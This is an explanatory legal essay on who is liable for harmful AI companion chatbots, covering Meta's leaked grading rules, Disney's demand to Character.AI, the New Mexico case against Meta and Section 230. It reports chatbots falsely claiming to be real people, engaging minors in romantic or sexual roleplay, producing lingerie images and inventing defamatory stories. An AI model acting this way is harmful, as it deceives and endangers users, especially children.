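A right-of-publicity claim may fit the company better than the user. California's version of the right, as law professor Mark Lemley described it, prohibits taking someone's name or likeness "for commercial advantage". A fan who makes an Anne Hathaway chatbot usually earns nothing from it, whereas Meta runs the service as a business. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union leader who thought stars could bring a claim against Meta, said his union also wants a federal law against AI copies of people's voices and likenesses. Terms.Law, by contrast, warns Character.AI users that publicity claims are "personal exposure for you, not the platform". That seems too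 confident as a general rule, because although the person who picked the name may well be liable, that doesn't rule out liability for a company whose model produced the picture.

Chatbot characters based on celebrities can cause personal as well as financial harm. Crabtree-Ireland said that stars already deal with stalkers, and he worried that obsessive people would become attached to a chatbot that looks and talks like a real celebrity and claims to be one. The celebrity faces that risk whether an employee or a fan made the character. Hathaway's spokesman said she knew that people were using AI from Meta and other companies to make intimate images of her, and that she was considering her response.

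### Disney's demand

In September 2025, Disney sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter about user-created chatbots that imitated characters from Disney's classic films and from the Pixar, Star Wars and Marvel franchises. Disney alleged violations of copyright and of the Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute.

Disney also said some of the chatbots were "known, in some cases, to be sexually exploitive", and cited tests that two campaign groups ran with children's accounts. According to MLex's *Disney sends cease and desist letter to Character.AI* (2025), Disney said the chatbots also misled people, including vulnerable young people, into thinking Disney had licensed and endorsed them.

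Disney accused Character.AI itself of having chosen "to systematically reproduce, monetize, and exploit" its characters. A Character.AI spokesperson replied that users had created the characters and that the company removes content quickly when rights holders report it. The company also said it wanted to give rights holders tools to bring their own characters to the service and earn money from them. It had taken down the characters Disney complained about.

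The removal was incomplete at first. Synnistry's *What Disney’s Cease and Desist Means for Character.AI* reports that Elsa, Darth Vader and Mickey Mouse were gone by early October, but Hannah Montana and Percy Jackson were still available.

In its reply, Character.AI named users as the source of the characters, but it then removed those characters at Disney's request. Under the company's terms, a user who had written an Elsa character owned it "as between you and Character.AI", which gave the user no rights against Disney. The episode shows how much control the company had, but it shows less about who should pay, because a host can remove a character it didn't write.

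In the law review note *Infringement Through Imitation*, Herrera (2026) goes further and concludes that such characters most likely infringe copyright. She argues that the platform should be liable, not the users, because the platform generates, distributes and controls the characters. Her argument is strongest on the replies, the pictures and the audience, and less convincing on the choice of character. A model that learned about Elsa from its training data may need little more than her name to play her, so the user may contribute only one word, but the model would not play Elsa without it.

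### Choosing the part and writing the lines

Creators have a reasonable claim to be a character's authors. They decide who the character is, they can write sample dialogue for the model to copy, and they can test the result before anyone else uses it. If they publish the character, it appears under their account name. Some creators put a great deal of work into their characters, and borrowing familiar elements doesn't rule out authorship, just as a novelist who borrows a stock detective still writes a novel.

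The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that harmful dialogue on Character.AI comes from the company's "own system and training", and "not from a user's independent expression". Character.AI calls its characters user-generated. The company is describing the characters, while the Attorney General is describing what they say, so the two statements conflict less than they seem to. The distinction matters under Section 230, the US law that shields services from liability for other people's information, because that protection depends on who created or developed the material.

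A few words can settle how a character behaves, so the volume of text is a poor measure of the creator's share of the work. By volume, that share is tiny, because a 1,000-character description might take a minute to read aloud and the model could use it to produce replies for years. But if Tom makes Nonna Pia a dominatrix, that one word explains far more of the next thousand replies than its length suggests.

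It is more useful to imagine changing one part and keeping the rest. Suppose we gave Tom's definition to a different company's model, and then gave his original model a definition by someone else. The trouble is mainly Tom's work if it follows his definition, and mainly the company's if it stays with the model. Even an imperfect comparison can help. For example, the celebrity characters' invitations to meet resemble those that Reuters got from Billie and Meta's other personas, which suggests they came from something the characters shared. Meta is making a similar change by moving existing characters to newer models. If Nonna Pia had been harmless for two years and began insulting people after the move, we would first suspect the new model.

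The swap won't always give a clear answer. Some replies need both a suggestive definition and a permissive model, and the person chatting can also influence what the character says. If Amira spends an hour coaxing Nonna Pia into being cruel, Amira is partly responsible, although a company that invites millions of people to play with its characters should expect some of them to do this.

A company that faced full liability for every reply would also probably allow only bland characters, and people who write good ones would lose something they value. Many characters are supposed to be unpleasant, and a villain who breaks off to recite safety advice is unconvincing. I don't think these concerns excuse advances from a chatbot posing as a real singer, but they are a reason to ask what the company knew and could have prevented, rather than treat every nasty line as its fault.

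## What did Meta's internal rules allow in romantic roleplay, and who decided?

In August 2025, Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. Staff and contractors who built and trained the company's chatbots used it to check which replies they should treat as acceptable. It applied to Meta AI, the general assistant, and to the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

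### Where Meta drew the lines

Most of the lines below come from Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, a reprint of the Reuters report. The line on sexual actions comes from *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*.

| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Romance with a child | "Romantic or sensual" conversation | Describing sexual actions to the child in roleplay |
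| A child's looks | Remarks on the child's attractiveness | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
| False claims about a living person | A made-up article with a note that it is untrue | The same article without the note |
| A request for a topless Taylor Swift | A picture of her holding an enormous fish | The topless picture |

The age limit in the second row protected children under 13, which is strange because Meta doesn't allow them on Facebook or Instagram. One example of an acceptable reply involved an eight-year-old. Reuters quoted no matching limit for users aged 13 to 17, although the ban on describing sexual actions covered any child. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Democratic senator Markey (2025) also remarked on the examples involving children.

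Meta's rules on accuracy were loose. Its chatbots could not give definitive legal, medical or financial advice in phrases like "I recommend", but they could invent an article claiming that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, provided they added a disclaimer. Horwitz's report on the death of Thongbue Wongbandue quoted another example, in which a chatbot could say that doctors treat advanced colon cancer by poking the stomach with healing crystals. The reason given was that there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". That is hard to reconcile with the disclaimer rule, and different people may have written the two passages. The lack of an accuracy requirement helps explain why the rules did not stop Big sis Billie from claiming to be real.

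None of the lines Reuters quoted from the rules depends on who wrote the character. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, also made no exception for user-created characters when he described the replies that "AI characters" could give.

Meta distinguished between what a user posts and what its model generates. In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), Horwitz was fairly sure that a user could post a picture of Swift with exaggerated breasts, which Meta AI was not allowed to make. For romantic messages to children, the rules were stricter for users than for chatbots. Horwitz thought an adult who sent a child such messages on Facebook would certainly be breaking Meta's rules, but the standards allowed a chatbot to send them.

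It's hard to see why the rules on children should be laxer for the company's own software than for a stranger. Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that the law on this was unsettled. But she said that a company producing troubling material itself was "morally, ethically and technically" a different question from letting a user post it.

### How the rules reached a character

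Suppose a lonely man tells Nonna Pia, the retired cook, that he loves her, and she replies that she has been waiting for him to say so. A contractor grading that reply would find that the standards allowed romantic roleplay with adults and leave the reply alone. If the standards had prohibited it, the contractor would have marked the reply down, and training on many such grades would have made the model less likely to answer that way.

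Meta's characters run on a shared model, so the contractor's grade would affect both the staff's Nonna Pia and Tom's. The contractor would not need to know which one had produced the reply.

According to the document, "acceptable" replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Horwitz described them to Hendrix as replies that might be a little unfortunate but that Meta wouldn't adjust the model to prevent. In these standards, Meta told the people training its model not to object to certain kinds of romance, whereas xAI instructed Ani's model to behave like a jealous girlfriend.

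### Meta's explanation

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that let chatbots flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. Stone said the passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibited sexualising children and sexualised roleplay between adults and minors. He said Meta should never have allowed such conversations and acknowledged that it had enforced its policies inconsistently.

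Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters raised. One made an exception to the ban on hate speech that allowed Meta AI to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The company declined to comment on that example or to give Reuters the updated document. It also kept the rules that allowed romantic roleplay with adults.

Engadget recalled in *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* that a Meta representative had given it a slightly different explanation, saying the passages were hypotheticals rather than policy. Horwitz disagreed and told Hendrix that this was an operational document the company was using to train the model.

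Horwitz has the stronger argument. Every example in a grading manual is hypothetical at first, but contractors follow it when they grade similar replies. If a separate policy said the opposite, they might never have seen it.

The passages look deliberate, though approving them may have been a mistake. They included a general permission, a worked case, a reason for accepting it, and a carefully considered limit on acceptable talk. But the document ran to more than 200 pages, and people could have approved it without reading every line.

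### Who asked, and what Meta had already heard

The day after the report, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation through the Senate subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, which he chaired. In a letter printed in his office's *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (2025), he asked who had approved the rules and how long they had been in effect. He gave Meta until 19 September to produce every draft and final version of the rules, a list of the products they governed, and documents showing who had decided to change them.

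In his letter of 8 September, Markey asked how staff added examples to the document, who had to approve them, and whether the people who test Meta's chatbots for dangerous behaviour used the document. The answers would show whether the passages on children were one employee's work or the product of several meetings. As far as is publicly known, Meta hasn't named whoever wrote those passages.

In late August, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies, citing the leaked rules and warning that companies would be held accountable for knowingly harming children.

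Meta had already received a more specific warning on 27 May 2025, when officials from 28 states wrote to its chief legal officer about a Wall Street Journal investigation. In the letter, which the South Carolina Attorney General's Office (2025) published, they distinguished characters created by Meta from those created by its users. Meta's characters included imitations of the wrestler John Cena and the actor Judi Dench.

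The reported problems involved both Meta's own characters and user-created ones. Several of Meta's characters and the "vast majority" of the user-created ones had taken part in sexual scenarios with adults. Some adult characters had done the same with test accounts presented as children's, and some characters presented as children had done so with adults. The Cena character had engaged in sexual roleplay with a test account presented as a 14-year-old girl's.

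On this evidence, the user-created characters were worse, roughly as one would expect when anyone can write a suggestive definition. However, the letter includes no count, and the officials say Meta had approved these characters and recommended them as "popular". A sample of popular characters is evidence about the ones Meta was helping people find, but perhaps not much evidence about the average one.

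The officials asked Meta to say by 10 June whether it had removed safeguards to allow sexual or romantic roleplay, and whether users under 18 could still access it. The passages allowing romantic talk with children were still in the standards when Reuters asked about them in August. The officials hadn't mentioned the standards and may not have known they existed, but Meta's legal staff had approved them. It is harder to treat the passages as an oversight when the company's lawyers knew about the standards and the officials' questions gave them a reason to check.

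### The documents from New Mexico

More about who decided came out in a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed against Meta in December 2023. The suit was at first mainly about child predators and addictive design on Meta's social networks. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reported that in November 2025 Torrez won a dispute over whether the case could include records about Meta's chatbots. Meta had told the court that producing the records was "entirely infeasible" so close to the trial.

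A court filing by the state made some of Meta's internal emails and messages public in January 2026. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), the state alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations and refused to impose reasonable safeguards.

Two of those staff had objected in January 2024. Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not consider it "advisable or defensible" to create and market a product that made romantic characters under 18 for adults. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to stop adults from creating such characters because "it sexualizes minors".

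Their objection was partly about user-created characters, and they made it six months before Meta opened AI Studio to the public in the United States. Even without knowing what any particular user would write, they could foresee what some adults would do with the tool, and they thought Meta should block that use. Meta therefore can't easily claim that it was surprised.

The documents on Zuckerberg's view are less direct, and he wrote none of those cited in the filing. In a February 2024 message, an employee whose name is blacked out wrote that Zuckerberg wanted to block "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults from using under-18 characters "for romance purposes".

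According to a summary of a 20 February meeting, he wanted to frame the subject around "general principles of choice and non-censorship", and thought Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed" and let adults have "racier" conversations about sex.

Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He said even those documents showed that Zuckerberg had wanted to keep explicit characters away from younger users and to stop adults from creating romantic characters under 18.

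The February message supports Stone on the second point. Zuckerberg seems to have agreed with Sinha and Davis about whether adults should be offered romantic characters under 18. The Wall Street Journal found such characters the following year, and the more likely explanation is that Meta had failed to carry out his decision.

He is less convincing about teenagers. A ban on explicit conversations with "at least younger teens" might not cover older teenagers at all, and it would still allow romantic conversations with younger ones if they weren't explicit. The Content Risk Standards drew a similar line, allowing romantic talk with children but not descriptions of sexual actions. The similarity suggests a link between the February meeting and the wording of the standards, but no document made public so far shows one, and the date of the passages on children is unknown.

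Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, also had doubts. He worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions and asked in an email, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for"? He also expected a public backlash. Sinha, Davis and Clegg did not respond to Reuters.

### Parental controls

Meta's staff also disagreed over whether parents should be able to switch the chatbots off. In March 2024, one employee told another that they had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by "Mark". The exchange also mentioned work on "Romance AI chatbots" that would be open to users under 18.

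This evidence is second-hand at best, since the employee was repeating what the group's leaders had said about Zuckerberg. The leaders may have overstated his decision so they could end an argument. Meta could settle this by releasing a record of the decision, if there is one.

In its statement to Engadget, Meta didn't address what Zuckerberg had decided in 2024. The company said that parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram, which gives parents less control than being able to turn the chatbots off. It also said it had announced further controls in October 2025.

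If the employee's account is correct, this decision affected company-designed and user-created characters equally. A parent with a working switch could have blocked Big sis Billie and every user-created character together, without having to work out who created each one.

### What a written rule can prove

Someone at Meta had described a chatbot talking romantically with a child and classed the conversation as acceptable. That written rule is strong evidence that the company had foreseen such conversations.

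It is also evidence of choice, because Meta could have put the same conversation in the other column. Hawley's request for the drafts matters because the strength of this evidence depends on who wrote the line and whether the people who approved it had read it. If a lawyer argued for the wording over several drafts, that would show a much clearer choice by the company than if a contractor had added it and nobody had noticed.

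Meta's standards covered what its model could say through any character, including one that a user had written, whereas Ani's prompt is evidence only about Ani. If Tom's Nonna Pia had flirted with a 15-year-old in early 2025, Tom's definition might explain why she was affectionate, but the standards would show that Meta had been willing to let her flirt with a child.

Willison (2025) called documents of this kind some of the best available on how AI systems "can be expected to behave", and regretted that companies keep them confidential. But actual behaviour can differ greatly from expected behaviour, so the rules don't establish how often Meta's chatbots talked romantically with children. Even when trainers would accept a reply, a model may rarely produce it, or a filter may block it.

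A ban is no better as a measure. Meta's celebrity characters produced lingerie pictures even though its policies banned them.

Tests come closer to measuring how often chatbots break the rules. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that Damon McCoy, an expert witness for New Mexico, cited Meta's own tests, in which its chatbots broke its content policies up to 67% of the time. Meta replied that the tests had revealed problems in a product that it then decided not to launch. Testers also try to provoke bad answers, so their failure rate should be higher than the rate in ordinary use. The figure is an alarming measure of how easily the safeguards failed, but it doesn't mean that two-thirds of children's conversations broke the policies.

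Measuring how often romantic talk ordinarily comes up would require a representative sample of teenagers' conversations, which only Meta has, and a definition of romantic talk that different readers would apply in the same way.

### The rules after August 2025

Meta replaced the passages on children with stricter rules. In September 2025, Business Insider obtained newer guidelines for the contractors who train Meta's chatbots. The guidelines banned romantic roleplay if the user was a minor or asked the chatbot to play one. Chatbots could still discuss child abuse as a subject, for example by explaining to a teenager what grooming is.

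As reported, these rules depended on the ages of the user and the character, and again not on who created the character. They were clearer than the old ones because a contractor no longer had to decide whether a romantic reply to a child was sensual or sexual. But they worked only if Meta knew, or could guess, that the user was a child.

Meta went further in January 2026 and paused teenagers' access to all its AI characters. It told Engadget that the pause would last until an updated version with parental controls was ready, but gave no date. Teenagers could still use Meta AI, which the Content Risk Standards had also covered.

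The pause protects teenagers better than a rule about wording because it keeps them from opening the characters at all. It doesn't protect teenagers who give a false age that Meta's systems fail to detect. It also has no effect on adults like Wongbandue, whose conversation with Billie broke none of the romantic rules that Reuters reported.

Outsiders know little about Meta's current rules for romantic roleplay with adults. Meta may have changed them when it moved its existing characters to newer models, which need new training.

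### What the New Mexico courtroom decided

In the first of two trial phases in the New Mexico case, from 2 February to 24 March 2026, a jury heard consumer protection claims under the state's Unfair Practices Act. It found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience, according to WTOP's *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026). The jury counted 75,000 violations at the maximum of $5,000 each, for a total of $375 million, less than a fifth of what the state had asked for.

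The verdict established nothing specific about chatbots. The judge told the jurors to count people under 18 in New Mexico who used Meta's platforms because they weren't properly informed of the alleged risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been. The total doesn't distinguish a teenager misled about a chatbot from one misled about Instagram's recommendations.

In May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the rest of the case without a jury to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued on 6 August, held that it had. Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the harm, bringing the total to $942 million.

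Chatbots take up four of the judgment's 201 numbered paragraphs. In one, Biedscheid found that the harm extended to people using Meta's chatbots "in a sexualized way". He relied on Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, who had testified about how adults and teenagers could misuse the chatbots. The judge did not discuss the Content Risk Standards or Zuckerberg's part in the decisions, so his ruling doesn't settle whether the state was right about either.

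The other three paragraphs contain an order and the reason for it. Meta had argued at length that teenagers often get around its age checks and safety tools. But Biedscheid wrote that the company had expressed "exasperated surprise" that people weren't using chatbots as instructed. He thought Meta should have expected users to behave maliciously or mischievously with a chatbot, in ways that could harm themselves or others.

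He ordered Meta to stop New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Meta must also stop adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with someone under 18. The order on adults closely resembles what Sinha and Davis wanted in January 2024. The order on teenagers is stricter than the position the employee attributed to Zuckerberg, since it covers all romance and everyone under 18.

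Judge Biedscheid did not distinguish between Meta's own characters and those its users had created. Because he wrote of "Meta's" chatbots, the company could perhaps argue that Tom's Nonna Pia belongs to Tom. That argument seems unlikely to succeed, because the judge based his order on the view that Meta should foresee what people will do with its chatbots, and this is at least as true of a character written by a user.

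The order has other limits. Biedscheid excluded WhatsApp from all the measures he ordered, although Meta's content standards had covered chatbots there. He also did not restrict romance between adult users and adult characters, so the order would not have prevented Billie's messages to Wongbandue. And he concluded that federal privacy law kept him from requiring children to submit personal data to prove their age, so a ban for under-18s depends on how accurately Meta estimates who is under 18.

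Meta told Fortune (2026) that it disagreed with the ruling and would appeal. The measures apply only in New Mexico, and Meta has no deadline for introducing them, according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). They are meant to last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond, a financial guarantee that it will pay if it loses. Torrez told Source NM that the appeal could take "months, if not years".

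Even the New Mexico Department of Justice didn't present this as a case about chatbots. Its briefing on the result, *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), lists ten reforms the state won, but not the chatbot order. Fortune reported that Torrez is preparing a separate suit against an AI company over a chatbot that he says children have become emotionally attached to.

### Romantic roleplay at xAI and OpenAI

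xAI's rules are harder to compare with Meta's because no similar grading manual from xAI has become public. Most of what is known comes from the instructions given to its models, such as Ani's. We can't tell from those instructions how xAI's trainers handled a romantic reply to someone who appeared to be 15.

If xAI's age restriction on Ani had worked everywhere, it would have been stricter for teenagers than Meta's rule in mid-2025, even though Ani was far more explicit than anything Meta was known to have written for Billie.

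OpenAI has treated user-created chatbots separately. When it opened a store for customised versions of ChatGPT in January 2024, its rules banned any that were "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship". Quartz found several "girlfriend" chatbots in the store within days. The rule applied to a chatbot's intended purpose, which a reviewer could often tell from its name. Because Meta's standards covered individual replies, they could also catch a character with an innocent description that turned romantic mid-conversation.

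OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. In December 2025, it added principles for users under 18 that told the model to avoid immersive romantic roleplay with them, even if it wasn't explicit. Four months earlier, Meta's standards had allowed romantic conversation with a child. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that ChatGPT would provide erotica to adults who verified their age starting in December, a date the company missed.

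Publishing a rule lets a parent or regulator object before a child gets hurt, though the model may still break it, as the girlfriend chatbots showed. Meta's passages on romance with children went through its lawyers, policy staff and chief ethicist, and the company withdrew them only after a reporter had read them.

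## Does Section 230 protect a company when a user wrote the character?

Section 230, a 1996 US law, shields online services from claims over information that somebody else provided, so a company sued over a chatbot may be able to avoid liability without defending its rules or intentions. If a man posts a lie about his neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the man but usually can't sue Meta. A company that hosts user-created characters would like courts to treat it like Meta and the character's creator like the man who posted.

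### What the company has to show

A company claiming Section 230 protection has to show three things, according to *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring on a case about Instagram. The company must provide or use an "interactive computer service", the claim must treat the company as the "publisher or speaker" of the information at issue, and that information must come from "another information content provider".

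A chatbot app is almost certainly an interactive computer service, so the main arguments are about who is speaking and who provided the words. Congress defined an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information. The words "in part" mean that a sentence can have two providers, so a company that helped create it can't claim protection just because a user helped too.

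Read literally, the phrase would leave very little protected, since every website contributes something to what its users post, if only the layout. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, addressed this problem in Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008). The site, which matched people who wanted to share a home, made them state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children by choosing from answers it supplied. The court held that the site had helped develop the discriminatory parts of their profiles. Under its test, a website loses protection if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct".

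The site also had a blank box for further comments, where some users wrote discriminatory demands of their own. It kept its protection for those because it had published them as written and hadn't asked for them. A company can therefore contribute a good deal to a page and keep its protection, as long as it didn't contribute to what made the page unlawful. Roommates.com lost its protection for other content but still won the case, because the same court held in 2012 that fair housing law did not cover people's choice of roommates.

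Lemmon v. Snap, a 2021 Ninth Circuit decision, gave plaintiffs a different way to sue. A Snapchat filter displayed a user's speed, and many users allegedly believed the app would reward them for exceeding 100 miles an hour. Young men died in a high-speed crash shortly after one of them opened the filter, and the parents of two of them sued Snap for negligent design. The court let the suit proceed because the parents were suing Snap as the maker of a product, not as a publisher. Snap could have made the app safer without editing or removing anyone's messages.

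On this reasoning, a claim about reward streaks, late-night notifications or a missing age check concerns the company's own design even when a user wrote the character, because the user didn't design those features.

### Meta's advertising tools

The ruling closest to the problem of user-created characters, Bouck v. Meta, is about advertisements. Investors sued over a "pump-and-dump" scheme, in which scammers talk up a cheap stock and sell their shares once the price has risen. The scammers advertised on Facebook and Instagram, and some ads appeared to show well-known people, such as the businessman Kevin O'Leary, promoting investment groups.

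The investors alleged that scammers had used Meta's tools to build the advertisements. One of these tools, Advantage+ Creative, uses generative AI to write variations of an advertiser's text and alter the pictures. According to Tushnet's blog post *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an advertisement for people interested in "making 10% weekly returns". Some of the results repeated the phrase, but others contained new lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

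Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers provided all the offending content. On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case on that ground. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the new lines without "inspiration from the scammers", but wrote that the language was "still the creation of Meta", as Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) reports.

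Seeborg had to assume that the investors' allegations were true. He wrote that if the evidence supported them, it would be enough to "disrobe Meta of Section 230 immunity" (quoted by the law firm Finnegan). Section 230 is a defence, so the company has to prove that it applies. At that stage, the investors needed only to show that there was a factual dispute about who had created the advertisements.

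On the same day, Seeborg decided a similar case the other way. In Suddeth v. Meta, financial advisers sued because scammers had used their names and faces in fake endorsements. They alleged that Meta had spread the advertisements to more people, but not that it had helped to write them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026) held that Section 230 barred most of their claims because Meta had only promoted what others had made. Seeborg relied partly on Doe v. Grindr (2025), a case about an underage boy assaulted by men he had met through a dating app. The Ninth Circuit rejected most of the claims in that case, reasoning that the app's features had only helped users communicate, so calling them a design problem did not avoid Section 230.

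Seeborg dismissed Bouck on 11 June. Meta had pointed out that if it had helped make the false statements, the case was about its own misstatements in connection with the sale of shares, and a 1998 federal law stops most people from bringing such a case as a class action under state law. Another judge in the same district followed this reasoning in two related cases on 17 July. The securities law wouldn't stop a suit over a character that flirts or gives dangerous advice, because that has nothing to do with shares. But the investors lost because of the same argument that had got them past Section 230, and other plaintiffs' arguments for getting past it could also undermine their claims in other ways.

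The March ruling also bears on how companies review characters. Meta said it couldn't have known the advertisements were fraudulent because software, not people, had checked them. Seeborg found this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use software. Tushnet objects that this reasoning punishes a company for having automated review instead of none, which is a fair worry for any service with millions of characters to check. Seeborg's point was about Meta's knowledge of the fraud, not Section 230, but a company that reviewed and approved a harmful character would probably face the same argument.

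### Nonna Pia and the butcher

Suppose Nonna Pia, the retired cook, falsely tells Amira that a real butcher called Bellini sold rotten veal and put three people in hospital. Amira repeats the story, Bellini loses customers, and he sues the company for defamation. His claim treats the company as the speaker of the accusation, so the Section 230 defence depends on who provided the accusation.

The Section 230 defence is weakest if the company's staff wrote Nonna Pia. Amira only asked where to buy veal, so she contributed nothing to the false claim about Bellini, and no other user was involved. It wouldn't help the company that its staff had never heard of him, because the defence depends on who created the information, not on whether they meant to. Similarly, no user supplied the address that Big sis Billie gave Thongbue Wongbandue.

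The company could still say that its model learned from other people's writing and only rearranges their words. A lawyer for Robby Starbuck, an activist who is suing Google over its chatbots, writes in the Daily Journal that this argument should fail if the false story did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. The law professor Eugene Volokh notes that people also speak by rearranging words they have come across, and nobody thinks that excuses them from libel. In a parallel case outside chatbots, a court treated the data company LiveRamp as a content provider because it was at least partly responsible for the dossiers it sold about people, according to *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* on Eric Goldman's blog.

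Now suppose Tom wrote Nonna Pia as a gossip who complains about the shops in her town. He never mentioned Bellini, and the model made up the story about the veal. Tom is responsible for the gossip, but gossip is lawful, and Bellini's claim depends on the story the model added. The company's position is arguably worse than Meta's was in Bouck, where the scammers had asked for the fraud itself and could look at each advertisement before running it. Tom never sees what Nonna Pia tells Amira.

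The company would have a slightly stronger defense if Tom had instructed Nonna Pia to accuse butchers of poisoning people, because he would have asked for the unlawful part and the model would only have picked the victim and filled in the details. A court that followed Bouck would still probably find the company responsible "in part".

The Section 230 defence is strongest if Tom typed the whole accusation into Nonna Pia's greeting. The app shows a greeting word for word, before the model has written anything, so the greeting field is much like the blank comment box on Roommates.com. Bellini could sue Tom, but probably not the company.

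That would probably hold even if the company had known about the greeting. Henson, in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, lists two precedents. In 1997 an appeals court protected AOL even though AOL had failed to remove defamatory posts after repeated notice, and in 2014 another appeals court protected a gossip site whose operator had chosen users' posts and commented on them. This is uncomfortable because it means a company's prior knowledge hardly matters when a user supplied the words.

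In some places, Section 230 protection might depend on whether the company recommended the character to the user. In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), a ten-year-old girl had died after trying a dangerous challenge from a video TikTok showed her. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that TikTok's recommendations to her were the company's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. If the company had recommended Nonna Pia to Amira, Bellini would prefer to sue in one of those states. Other appeals courts have held that Section 230 protects recommendations.

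| How the accusation reached Amira | Who provided the unlawful part | Section 230 defence |
|---|---|---|
| The model invented it for the staff's Nonna Pia | The company | Very weak |
| The model invented it for Tom's Nonna Pia | Mostly the company | Weak |
| Tom asked for accusations, and the model chose Bellini | Tom and the company | Weak, but arguable |
| The company's software drafted the greeting, and Tom accepted it | Tom and the company | Weak, but arguable |
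| Tom typed it into the greeting | Tom | Strong |

Tom might also put the accusation in the character definition, where the model could repeat it or add to it. If Nonna Pia repeats Tom's sentence exactly, the company can say that it passed on his words. If Tom wrote that three people were in hospital and Nonna Pia says that ten were and one died, the additions are the company's. Eric Goldman's blog suggests much the same division as one way to read Bouck, with Section 230 protecting verbatim copies of a user's text but not new material.

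For most conversations, then, Tom's authorship doesn't help the company much, because the greeting is only the first message.

Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property law, so Disney's copyright claim over an Elsa character would go ahead no matter who created it. But the right of publicity comes from state law, and Seeborg noted in Suddeth that the Ninth Circuit doesn't include state rights in that exception. A celebrity who sues Meta in California over a user's character might therefore face a Section 230 defence. That defence would be stronger for the name and photograph the user chose than for a lingerie picture Meta's own model produced.

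### Kentucky's argument

The Kentucky Attorney General anticipates a Section 230 defence in paragraph 50 of his complaint against Character.AI and answers it with two arguments. One is that the state is suing over the company's own conduct, including how it designed the service and what it said about safety, so the claims don't concern anyone else's speech. This resembles the argument that succeeded in Lemmon.

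The other argument is about the conversations themselves. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that they are "the very content that Defendants designed its bots to deliver", and points out that Character.AI controls the model's training, settings and safety filters. If he is right, the company is the provider of every reply, including replies from characters that users wrote, and he wouldn't need to prove that it created any of the characters itself. The company's position that users generate all the characters would be the natural starting point for a Section 230 defence.

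Several commentators agree with Kentucky that Section 230 doesn't cover generated text. The complaint cites the Harvard Law Review, which concluded that the law "likely does not protect" it. Volokh and Bambauer take the same view in *Can AI Libel You?*, a discussion of Starbuck's case. So does Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, according to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. During a Supreme Court argument in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated poems and polemics go "beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and so lack protection, according to GZERO Media. Neither Gorsuch's remark from the bench nor Cox's view of the law he co-wrote in the 1990s is binding.

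The best reply comes from three lawyers, Baran, Kim and Halberstadter. They think a platform should keep its Section 230 protection for tools like Meta's because the output depends on what the user types and the tools work the same way for honest and dishonest users. Courts have protected other neutral tools on this basis, even when the company knew some people were misusing them.

This reply is weak because a tool can be neutral about its users' purposes and still write the words. The tools in the older cases suggested keywords for users to choose from or showed a post to more people, but neither kind wrote a new accusation.

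Search engines are a better comparison for the defence. In 2016 a federal appeals court protected Google after its search results ran together text from two neighbouring court cases, making it look as if a man had been on trial for indecency with a child. Google's software had chosen and joined the words, but the court still treated them as content from other people. A company could argue that a language model does the same thing on a larger scale. That argument might work for a chatbot that summarises a web page and gets it slightly wrong, but it is hard to apply to a character who makes up a story about rotten veal, because no web page contains that story.

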